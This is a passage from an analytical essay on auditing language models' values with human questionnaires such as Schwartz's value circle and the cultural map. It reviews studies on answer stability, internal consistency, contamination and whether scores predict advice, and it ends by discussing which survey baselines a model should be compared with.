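| Universalism | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.81 |

Her score for benevolence has fallen by 0.19, although she says she cares about her friends exactly as much as before.

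Centring makes sense because it corrects for some people's habit of agreeing with almost everything. It also fits Schwartz's view that trade-offs between values guide action. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, so whether someone goes depends on how important the first group of values is to them relative to the second.

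A drawback of centring is that it removes any real difference in how much people care overall. Someone who answers 6 to every item and someone who answers 1 to every item both score zero on all ten values, even if the first is enthusiastic about everything and the second indifferent.

The arithmetic of centring also differs from the theory. In the example, power fell as much as benevolence, although power is next to achievement on the circle and benevolence is on the other side. The theory implies that people who care more about achievement will usually care more about power too. Only data can show whether they do, and centring slightly biases the data towards showing conflict. If people's scores on ten values were uncorrelated and had equal variance, centring would make every pair correlate at −1/(10 − 1), or about −0.11. But this affects all pairs alike, so it can't explain why the values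 form a circle in a particular order.

### How well the circle fits, and what it leaves out

To test the order, researchers usually calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates, then use multidimensional scaling to plot the values as points, with strongly correlated ones close together. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) used 97 samples from 44 countries, and Schwartz later found support for the circle in 67 countries. In 2022, he wrote that people everywhere experience the conflicts between the circle's larger groups of values, and that conflicts between particular values, such as tradition and hedonism, are "near-universal".

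Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found the expected structure in all 13 of their representative or nearly representative samples and in all but six of 110 others. In those six, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the two main oppositions were visible, but several of the ten values were not clearly separate. Schwartz and Bardi attribute this to the questionnaire, which asked people to rate abstract words such as "social justice" on a nine-point scale, a task they think doesn't suit everyone.

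This reply could protect the theory from any bad result, since anyone can say that respondents misunderstood the questions whenever their answers don't form the circle. But Schwartz has tried to make the questions easier. He wrote the descriptions of people for respondents who struggled with abstract words, and Schwartz (2025) and several survey researchers have since replaced the European Social Survey's 21 items with 20 shorter and simpler ones. If answers from the same populations still don't form the circle with the easier questions, the reply will be much weaker.

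Completeness is harder to test, and Schwartz says that no test could be definitive. His best evidence comes from 18 countries where local researchers added as many as six values that they thought the survey had missed. Schwartz assigned each addition to one of the ten basic values in advance, and the additions correlated with the other values as he expected. This is a fair test of whether the list has obvious gaps, but it is less good at showing whether the ten headings describe the additions well. For example, if a woman converts to a new religion and breaks with her family over it, her faith raises her score for respecting custom, because the questionnaire counts religious belief under tradition.

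Other psychologists think the list is too long. Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory has only six types of value: excitement, promotion, existence, suprapersonal, interactive and normative. Gouveia sorts them by whether they serve the individual, other people or both, and by whether they express a need to survive or to thrive. In *A cross-cultural investigation of the Functional Theory of Human Values*, Vilar (2020) tested the theory in 20 countries, because most earlier research on it came from Brazil, and found support for the six types. Vilar also found that values with similar goals rise and fall together over people's lives. Gouveia emphasises this agreement between values, which he calls congruence, while Schwartz emphasises how values conflict.

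Schwartz et al. (2012) refined the theory by dividing its values more finely, into 19. They split benevolence and universalism, for instance, into several parts, so caring for nature gets its own score. They report that each of the 19 values correlates differently with external variables, which is a reason to keep them separate.

Lists of six, ten and nineteen values need not contradict each other, because Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that can be divided more or less finely, like a colour wheel. That is a good answer to the complaint that ten is an arbitrary number, but auditors still have to choose a list. A chatbot whose answers show concern for forests and impatience with foreigners would get a middling score for universalism on the list of ten, and two very different scores on the list of nineteen, which splits universalism up. Treating the circle as a continuum also doesn't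 help with values that may not belong on it at all, such as honesty towards strangers.

### The ranking that most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi found that people around the world have surprisingly similar value priorities. They used the 13 samples already mentioned, together with about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and about 19,000 students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence came first on average, with self-direction and universalism close behind. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, stimulation and tradition were near the bottom, and power was last. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with this general pattern.

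Groups can disagree even when their average ratings correlate as highly as these. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Some national samples were also narrow. South Africa's matched the general pattern most closely of the 13 samples, but it consisted of 249 employed white people in the town of Midrand. In all the samples of black African teachers and students, people put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines.

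African teachers' ratings correlated at 0.80 with the worldwide pattern and at 0.92 with ratings from other African countries. For students, the figures were 0.73 and 0.94. Schwartz and Bardi accept that this is a consistent alternative ranking. They suggest that unreliable answers partly explain why some of these samples fit the worldwide pattern so badly, but random error would not make people agree with each other. It would be more accurate to call the worldwide pattern a ranking that most of the countries they studied share than to call it the human ranking.

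They call the average ranking a "normative baseline", mainly in the statistical sense in which a doctor has norms for children's height, and argue that a group's values are easier to understand when compared with it. This is useful advice for auditors. For example, Ye and colleagues' finding that language models favour universalism and benevolence over power and achievement is less remarkable than it sounds, because schoolteachers in most countries do the same, though they rank achievement somewhat higher.

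### Whether self-transcendence is the better end

The names of the values in Schwartz's circle make it easier to read as a ranking, although a circle has no top and should be harder to read that way than the cultural map. "Self-transcendence" sounds like something a person might work towards for years, while "self-enhancement" sounds like vanity. The definitions also make universalism, which includes understanding and tolerance, sound better than power, which includes dominance over people. Schwartz could have defined power as a willingness to take charge and universalism as a concern for distant people that may come at the expense of one's own family. When Schwartz and Bardi explain why teachers care more about universalism than students do, they suggest that it has a "maturity component", which is close to how the invented Family Maturity Scale describes values.

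To explain the shared ranking, they argue that societies need, above all, cooperation within families and other close groups. Next, they need people who are willing to work and to think of new solutions. Finally, people need to satisfy some of their own desires, which a society can allow as long as this doesn't undermine the group's goals. If that is right, the values at the top are there because groups that teach them do well, and readers who want their society to do well have some further reason to approve of the ranking.

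But the reason is limited, because what is good for a group may be bad for some of its members. Conformity helps a village run smoothly, and it may do so by keeping a talented daughter at home. The theory also doesn't recommend eliminating any of the ten values. Schwartz says that parents and teachers have to accept a certain amount of hedonism and stimulation, even when these are disruptive. A society in which nobody cared about achievement or power might have too few surgeons or mayors. So the theory doesn't imply that more self-transcendence is always better, and an auditor who treats a high score as good is adding a judgement that the theory doesn't make.

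Schwartz's account of how values change is less even-handed. He says people usually come to care more about what they can get, so those whose jobs give them freedom value self-direction more. Power and security are exceptions, because people value them more when they lack them. Schwartz relates this to Maslow's distinction between growth needs and deficiency needs. A high score on power or security can therefore look like a symptom of hardship, as a high score on survival values does on the cultural map.

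### Language models on the circle

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers form the circle. Six models, all now out of date, answered a 57-item questionnaire for the 19 values. Each model completed it 300 times with each of five prompts. The first prompt contained only the instructions. The second added a person's name, and the third added a description with age, gender, job and hobby. The fourth added a "value anchor", which told the model to answer as someone who holds one particular value, such as obeying all laws. The fifth used short character sketches that the models had written.

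The team treated the 300 runs as 300 people. They centred the answers, calculated how the values correlated, drew the map, and rotated it to match a map from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table gives the sum of the squared distances between the two maps for four of the models, run with their randomness setting at zero. Smaller numbers mean a better match.

| Model | Instructions only | Name | Age, gender, job and hobby | Value anchor |
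|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The circle describes how people differ from each other. If one perfectly consistent person filled in the questionnaire 300 times, her answers would hardly vary, and no circle would appear. The models' answers also hardly varied when they were given only instructions, so the poor match in the first column is weak evidence that a model has incoherent values until someone gives it a character. The models' conflicting answers to questions about the same value are better evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4 also ranked following rules first, where humans rank it 16th, and caring for people close to it 18th, where humans rank it first.

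The value anchors produced the necessary variety by assigning the runs different places on the circle. The result is still interesting because the prompt mentioned only one value and the models adjusted the rest, giving high scores to values near the anchor and low scores to distant ones. Rozen and colleagues think this shows an implicit understanding of how human values are related. It may, but the models could also have learned the pattern from the many published descriptions of Schwartz's theory.

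Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, looked for trade-offs in what models write. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 500 prompts about opinions and moral choices, and told them to answer as someone who strongly or slightly values, or strongly or slightly rejects, a given value. Another model ranked each answer among texts whose support for the value the team had already estimated, which gave a score from −10 to 10. The effect of the instruction is the difference it makes to that score:

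Δ = score with the instruction − score without it

When the team asked for two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up, but with two opposed values the models tended to favour one. When told to reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, they often moved sharply away from one and barely moved on the other, or even moved slightly towards it. This is what we would expect from Schwartz's theory. However, a judge may also read a text that mocks obedience as favouring fun, so some of the conflict could come from the judging.

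Not all of the models' values were open to trade-offs. Phi-4 and Claude hardly changed when told to strongly reject benevolence, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a great deal. If a developer has trained a model never to act against people's welfare, benevolence is a limit on what that model will do. A ranking of values can't express such a limit, because ranking first only means that a value usually outweighs the others.

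The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate texts directly, they disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value for 48% of the texts. Ranking texts against each other reduced the disagreement to 29%.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, ran into the same problem. They collected 588 one-sentence morals that people in 14 countries had drawn from summaries of novels, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had drawn from the same summaries. Both models then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. These are some of their results for the morals that people wrote:

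| Value | Share of human morals, according to GPT-4o | Share of human morals, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3% | 65.1% |
| Self-direction | 16.2% | 42.0% |
| Benevolence | 12.9% | 29.3% |
| Tradition | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Power | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| None of the ten | 35.9% | 4.8% |

Wu and Piper point out that the two models agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no decisions and ranked the values similarly (a rank correlation of 0.867). The 85.3% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the answers were "no". GPT-4o found a value in only about 11% of its decisions, so an annotator who always answered "no" would have agreed with it about 89% of the time.

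The similar order is better evidence, and some of the study's conclusions hold whichever model does the marking. By both models' counts, power and hedonism appeared less often in the models' morals than in people's. But the size of a difference can depend heavily on which model does the counting. By GPT-4o's count, security appeared in 44.9% of its own morals, 27.6 percentage points more than in people's. By Gemini's count, that gap was 7.9 points. Wu and Piper also say that the models neglect achievement, yet by Gemini's count it appeared slightly more often in the models' morals than in people's.

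The last row of the table bears on whether Schwartz's list is complete. If GPT-4o's labels are right, more than a third of the lessons people take from stories express none of the ten values. Some of those lessons aren't about values, such as one reader's "Fate takes strange paths", which doesn't recommend anything. But whether the list covers nearly everything or leaves out a third depends here on how readily the annotator counts a lesson as expressing a value.

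### Motives in a system without needs

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a 40-item version of the questionnaire to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. All three rated self-transcendence highly. Contrary to Segerer's expectation, DeepSeek did not rate it higher than the others did. But DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower, even after adjusting for its generally lower ratings. The estimated effect reduced the odds of a higher rating to about an eighth, with a very wide 95% interval of 0.5% to 91% of the original odds.

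Segerer reads this low score for power as a sign of collectivist culture. Schwartz and Bardi's work gives two reasons for caution. They found that people in general rank power last on average, so a low score is not distinctively Chinese. They also say that researchers studying differences between cultures should use a separate set of dimensions, derived from comparing cultures, rather than the ten values, which come from comparing individuals.

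DeepSeek's comments on its ratings suggest a simpler explanation, which Segerer also considers. DeepSeek gave a low rating to the item about wanting to impress people, with the comment "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress anyone, but chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers judge it by its performance. Their ratings seem to reflect different approaches to how a chatbot should answer such a question more than different views on the importance of success.

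DeepSeek's answer is a reasonable objection to the questionnaire. Schwartz explains values by bodily needs, social coordination and the survival of groups. A language model has no body, so it is hard to say what a high score for hedonism would mean. Social coordination is a better fit, since a chatbot has to get on with its users, and politeness and helpfulness serve much the same purpose in its conversations as in conversations between people. It isn't clear which group a chatbot belongs to, or whether that group's survival depends on what the chatbot values.

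An auditor could reply that the theory of needs only explains where human values came from. Models learned to write from people who had those needs, so they may reproduce the pattern without its cause. That is enough to describe how a model answers, though the answers may not predict what the model does. But an auditor who takes this position can no longer use the theory's explanations, which are the reasons for many of its predictions. Schwartz expects people to value security more as they grow frail and power more when they are poor. His theory doesn't explain what would make a language model value either more. Some researchers prefer to derive lists of values from what models write, which at least avoids assuming that the human list applies.

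The reasons for the circle's oppositions may not apply to AI systems either. Achievement conflicts with benevolence in people because effort spent on their own success can't be spent on helping others. Gemini described its success as giving helpful and informative responses. For a system like that, the two goals largely coincide, and there is no obvious reason to place them on opposite sides of a circle. Yet with centring, if Gemini changed its answers to the achievement questions to "very much like me", its benevolence score would fall even if it remained exactly as helpful as before.

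## Whether human questionnaires measure anything in an AI system

Even if a chatbot has no needs that values could serve, its answers to Schwartz's questions might still reveal something lasting about it. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. A construct is something, such as benevolence or tolerance, that researchers can't observe directly and so infer from people's answers. The constructs in the four frameworks come from studying how people or countries differ. An auditor who gives a model the same questions assumes that the model has these constructs too, and that they produce its answers much as they would a person's.

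If that is true, the model should give roughly the same answer when someone rephrases a question, and its answers to different questions about the same value should be consistent. Its score should also help predict what it writes outside the questionnaire. People do all of this imperfectly, so a fair test would compare the model with people.

### Whether the answers stay the same

Nguyen and Ahmad tested stability when they repeated Tao and colleagues' audit with 12 models and 88 countries. They wrote 30 versions of the instruction, ten in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and "combative", which told the model to be direct. They also ran one version ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

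NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the ten repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 versions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. For GPT-4o's answers about national goals, these are 0.42, 1.14 and 0.67, so the ratio is about 2.3. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

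Excluding refusals, there were 117 usable pairs of a model and a question. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%) and above 2 in 14. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for GPT-4o-mini, which is from the same family.

The ratio is a little harsh, because adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. For national pride, Qwen2.5-7B has noise figures of 0.48 and 0.50 and a σ_culture of 0.70, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. The usual rule for independent errors, √(0.48² + 0.50²), would lower the ratio to 0.99. A bigger problem is that σ_culture, despite its name, measures the spread between models, not between cultures. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the "signal" would be close to zero, and even slight noise would count as a failure. The ratio therefore shows how well a question distinguishes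 between models, and much less about how well it distinguishes between countries such as Finland and Jordan.

A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan. Mistral was the extreme case, and Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. Some movement is reasonable, since a person told to be bold might also give bolder answers. But an auditor who tries only one tone can't know how much a model's position depends on it.

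A different problem is that models can refuse to answer, which kept Nguyen and Ahmad from placing two of them on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused the one about national pride. Developers often train models to avoid contested subjects, which are the ones on which countries differ most, so the map shows less about a model when this training succeeds. As an experiment, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This placed it nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Middle Eastern country was close.

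Schwartz's questionnaire has a similar problem when given to small models. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models each of the 40 questions ten times in identical words, and counted the questions on which the answer changed at least once. They also gave the models 1,613 scenarios that each required a choice between two actions.

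| Model | Questionnaire answers that changed | Choices of action that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

This measure counts a single move from 5 to 6 on a six-point scale as a change, so the 100% figure may overstate how erratic GLM4-9B was. Even so, the model never changed its choice of action, so its inconsistency seems to come more from the questionnaire format than from its opinions. Mistral's perfect score is also misleading, because only about a fifth of its questionnaire answers matched the originals after small changes to the prompt.

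In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found the same sensitivity in five much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now out of date. They used 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the words of an option instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

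Khan and colleagues also tested two assumptions that auditors make when they generalise. One is that a model that resembles a culture on a few issues will resemble it on others. They had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, grouped the countries by all six dimensions, and then grouped them again using only some. With few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human scores, so this is a reason to distrust extrapolation from Hofstede's dimensions for people as well as models.

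The other assumption is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. After the team optimised the prompt on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which are seldom extreme. Still, on these questions, the answers of people in almost any of the other countries would have been a better guide to Jordanians' views than those of a model prompted to answer as a Jordanian.

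### Whether the answers fit together

Stable answers could still reflect how a model uses the rating scale rather than the trait being measured. Personality questionnaires often check for this by including opposite statements, because someone who agrees that they worry a lot should disagree that they are usually calm. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the answers to the two kinds of statement in 56 models. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural values, gives the correlations as −0.69 to −0.82 among people and +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Models that chose high numbers for one kind of statement also tended to choose high numbers for its opposite, so most of the apparent differences between models came from how they used the scale.

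Suppose one model answers 4 to every statement on a five-point scale and another answers 2. If half the statements express the opposite of the trait and the auditor reverses their scores, both models average 3. If agreement always counts towards the trait, they score 4 and 2, and the auditor reports a difference in character. Schwartz's questionnaire and the original moral foundations questionnaire both score agreement this way. Centring, which subtracts each model's average answer, would remove the difference from Schwartz's scores, but moral foundations scores have no such correction.

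Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for what distinguishes models from each other. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, coping with emotion, and values. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty correlated with the first component at above 0.9 in absolute value.

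Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have an inner life. The models disagreed less about some statements, such as ones on mental imagery and inner speech, when told to answer as a typical human. A score built from those statements correlated with the component at 0.864. Three psychology students rated 289 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Statements about inner life tended to go with the high end of the component and socially desirable statements with the low end. This can affect a values questionnaire. For example, DeepSeek's remark that it had no personal goals lowered its score for achievement.

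The interpretation is only partial, because six properties that the students rated, including these two, explained 22.1% of the differences between statements. Shared influences, such as a wish to look good, also affect people's answers to unrelated questionnaires, so the 47.1% would be more informative alongside the same figure for people. But the result is a good reason not to assume that two models with different scores on one questionnaire differ in the trait it was written to measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from the same company, were 13 points apart on the component, a gap that covers most of the range.

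A single question can also involve more than one value. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, built a tool that uses a language model to label the values in a text, and ran it on the questionnaires. It found more than one value in 17 of the 40 items on Schwartz's questionnaire and in 4 of the 30 on the moral foundations questionnaire. For example, an item about being curious counts towards self-direction, but the tool also labelled it as stimulation.

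This is weaker evidence than the rest because it concerns the wording of the items rather than anyone's answers. Schwartz would also expect self-direction and stimulation to overlap, since they are neighbours on his circle of values. One of the moral foundations examples looks like a mistake by the tool, which tagged an item about fair laws with authority, apparently because it mentions the government. Someone can want fair laws without respecting authority. Still, if a model rates the curious person highly because it favours novelty, its self-direction score will rise for a reason the scoring key doesn't account for.

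### Whether the scores predict what a model writes

Most users never give a chatbot a questionnaire, so the important question for them is whether its scores reflect the advice it gives. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, using eight open models and 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. Each query came with five possible responses. In earlier research, 681 people had completed a values questionnaire and rated how close each response was to their own thinking. The earlier researchers tagged a response with a value if people who scored high on that value also tended to identify with the response.

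Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to write the tagged responses. For a value v, the score is

score(v) = average over queries of the average log P(response | query) for responses tagged v

Each model's responses gave a ranking of the ten values. Rankings from two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire agreed well with each other (average correlation 0.74), but their correlations with the ranking from the responses were only 0.31 and 0.28. For the longer version, the correlation with the responses ranged from 0.72 for one model to −0.08 for another. All eight models favoured power more in their responses than on the questionnaire, which suggests that the low scores for power in many audits may be due partly to presentation.

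The models didn't write these responses, so the test measures what they would be inclined to write rather than what they do write. When the researchers mixed the five responses with ten of a model's own, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15, which is reasonably close to what the model would write naturally. Longer responses are also less probable regardless of content, but the gap remained after correcting for length.

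Song and colleagues also told models to play roles, such as a young person or a right-wing one, and compared the change in the models' values with real differences in the European Social Survey. They scored the match from −1 (a change in the opposite direction) through 0 (an unrelated change) to 1 (a change in the same direction). The average was 0.60 on the longer questionnaire and −0.03 in the responses. None of these roles involved nationality, so the result may not carry over to cultural prompting. But it gives us some reason to doubt that a model that can fill in a survey like a Jordanian would also advise people as a Jordanian might.

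*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on the same test. The study turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered Schwartz's questionnaire and then chose actions, with each person seeing a small sample of the questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. By this test, the questionnaire predicts people's choices only slightly better than models' choices, so the weak correlation for models is not enough to show that they lack values that people have.

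The choices in that study may reflect the options more than anyone's values. All ten models chose almost identically, and their average correlated at 0.99 with the human participants' average. Two language models wrote the actions, and if the benevolent action was usually the most sensible advice, almost anyone would pick it. Song and colleagues did find that people's questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with, but both measures are self-reports.

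Economists have a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay to protect a forest. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares their methods with the evaluation of language models. Economists can sometimes check what people say against what they really pay. This check does not carry over directly to a model, which has nothing to lose by any answer. But economists can also test whether answers change when theory implies that they should, and this test does carry over. For instance, protecting a whole forest should be worth at least as much as protecting part of it. For values, the equivalent would be to predict how a model that really favoured benevolence would answer a new kind of request, and then check the prediction.

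### Models that recognise the questionnaire

Models often look coherent on Schwartz's questionnaire, which is odd if they are so inconsistent elsewhere. In Song and colleagues' data, differences between the values being measured accounted for 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23% by chance. In the realistic responses, they accounted for no more than chance would.

The researchers suspected that the models could recognise what the items were meant to measure. When asked, the models usually identified the value or trait behind a questionnaire item, with average accuracy scores (F1) between 0.69 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For the realistic responses, the average was 0.09. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. In a personality questionnaire, for example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps chatting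 when everyone else has nothing left to say. The share of variation explained by the traits fell from 49% to 24%. For Schwartz's values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Recognition therefore explains the coherence of the personality scores better than the coherence of the value scores.

Models may recognise the items from their training data, because researchers have published these questionnaires many times, often with the scoring rules. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including Schwartz's and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Given a list of traits, the models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 0.94. When asked to choose the answer that would produce a particular score, they missed by 0.45 points on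 average, compared with about 2 for random answers. GPT-5 missed by 0.10.

Much of what Han and colleagues call strong evidence of contamination doesn't require having seen the questionnaire. Anyone can tell that an item about wanting to be rich isn't measuring tradition. Recalling the wording is better evidence, but most models did poorly at it. Their attempts to reproduce items from memory scored 0.31 on average for similarity to the originals, while a bare definition of the trait scored 0.32. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 0.56 and correctly guessing 79% of the hidden key words.

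A model that can produce a desired score doesn't necessarily do so in an ordinary audit. People can also see what a questionnaire is about and present themselves well, but their answers might still describe their lives outside it. If training has taught a model that kindness is good and dominance is bad, and the model can identify the items that describe each, that is enough to produce a profile with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, whether or not the model's advice is kind.

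### A broad tendency or a precise position

Despite this noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the cultural map were in its self-expression half under the neutral instruction, at horizontal positions from 0.88 to 6.05. They included models from American, French and Chinese developers. On the other axis, six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Ye and colleagues also report a preference for self-expression over survival values in research that used World Values Survey questions.

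Some of this agreement may have little to do with values. Answers about happiness and trust count towards self-expression, so a model that has learned to sound cheerful and polite will score higher. But cheerfulness doesn't explain why GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 ("always justifiable") whatever the tone. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so the tendency might be weaker in Arabic or Chinese.

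*Measuring the Machine* defends survey comparisons as descriptions under controlled conditions, and its coarse measurements fit that limited aim. In pilot tests, models couldn't reliably spread their probabilities over the survey's ten-point scales, so its author merged the points into broad positive and negative categories. Khan and colleagues also say their results don't make evaluations of cultural alignment "fundamentally invalid".

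An auditor can therefore fairly say that many models, when asked in English, tend to answer survey questions as people in rich, liberal countries do. The evidence doesn't support naming one country as a model's closest match, because a friendlier prompt might change the result. It also doesn't show that the model's advice has the same tendency, so an auditor would have to test that separately.

### Calling the result the model's values

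The audits that use the map ask the model to answer as an average person would. When GPT-4o answers that homosexuality is always justifiable, it may be wrong about what the average person thinks, or it may be giving the answer it would give without that instruction. If it is wrong about the average person, better information about world opinion could correct the error without changing any advice the model gives. Changing the model's own answer would take further training. An auditor who reports the answer as "the model's values" has assumed that it is the model's own, and can't tell from the ten scores whether that is right.

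Calling questionnaire results a model's values also involves a judgement about what matters. Suppose power comes last in a model's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, but the model regularly advises people to put status before their friends. If we call the questionnaire result its values, we treat its self-description as more important than its advice. People who follow the advice might reasonably think the advice matters more.

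Calling a result a value can mean accusing a model of a bias that the answer format produced. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, but they had made it choose one side each time. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, first on a four-point scale with no middle option, and again found unequal preferences. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

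Neither format is obviously right. A well-trained model would answer "no preference" whether or not it had a slight leaning, and that leaning could matter if someone used the model to ration medical supplies. But reporting the forced choice as "GPT-4o values Pakistani lives more" makes it sound like a moral failing. The wording "GPT-4o favours Pakistan when it isn't allowed to call the lives equal" tells readers what the researchers did, so they can judge how much the result should worry them.

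## What is endorsed when a description becomes a baseline or a target

Suppose an auditor has solved every measurement problem. The survey is accurate, the model gives stable answers, and those answers match the advice it gives to users. The auditor finds that most people in a country think homosexuality is never justifiable, while the model answers that it is always justifiable. This finding doesn't settle whether anyone should change the model.

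Much of the research treats a closer match as an improvement. Dönmez and Falenska found that studies of value alignment typically judge a model by comparing its output with a distribution of values that comes either from people or from a theory. Written out, the reasoning behind a national target goes like this:

1. Most people in this country hold a certain value.
2. Therefore, a model should express that value when it talks to people there.

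The conclusion doesn't follow. It would follow if we added the premise that a model should share the values of most people in its user's country. But no survey can support that premise, because the premise is about what a model should do and surveys only record what people think.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes this point with David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply that something ought to happen. Anyone who draws such a conclusion therefore needs a "bridge premise" about what ought to happen. Developers who train models on human choices have only facts about those choices. Someone may choose one answer over another out of deep conviction or on a whim, or because they are going along with other people, misreading the options or trying to influence the model. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further data about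 behaviour can show what people ought to choose.

This argument conflates two problems. Whether someone chose on a whim is a question of fact, which researchers can investigate by asking for reasons or repeating the question a month later. Spizzirri is right, however, that more interviews won't settle whether a sincere conviction deserves a model's agreement. But other kinds of evidence need a bridge premise too. A doctor who goes from "this drug prevents strokes" to "you should take it" assumes, uncontroversially, that the patient is better off without a stroke. Under Hume's argument, developers can still set a target, but they have to defend the premise behind it, and the premises behind cultural targets are much easier to dispute than the doctor's.

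### Four standards and their premises

Auditors and developers could compare a model with several standards, and each needs a different premise.

| Standard | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The world average | On contested questions, a model should take the average position, with everyone's opinion counting equally |
| The user's country | A model should share the values of its user's compatriots |
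| The centre of the map | A position halfway between two poles favours neither |
| Equal weight on every dimension | Everything on the framework's list matters equally |

The world average is appealing partly because, like voting, it counts each person equally. But voters know what they are deciding, whereas nobody asked the survey respondents who gave their opinion of abortion, for instance, how a chatbot should talk about it. An average of opinions can also be badly wrong. If someone had polled the world in 1850 on whether women should vote, the average answer would probably have been no, and a model that matched it would have given the same answer. In practice, "the world" also means the countries with survey data. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, which compares models with survey answers in four languages, takes its global baseline from surveys in 92 countries.

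A developer could have two different reasons for matching a model to the average values of the user's country. One is that someone in Jordan probably shares many values that are common there, so the national average is a sensible first guess if the model knows nothing else about her. The other is the idea that Jordanians are entitled to decide how a chatbot behaves in Jordan. The reason matters when a user disagrees with her compatriots. If the average is only a guess, the model should drop it as soon as she says what she thinks, but if it has authority, the model should keep following it despite her disagreement.

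The centre of the cultural map depends on which countries took part in the survey and how the mapmakers scaled the axes, so it is not the neutral choice it appears to be. Under the formulas that Tao and colleagues used, a respondent who gave exactly the average answer to all ten questions would land at 0.38 on the horizontal axis and −0.01 on the vertical one, slightly to the right of the point where both axes are zero.

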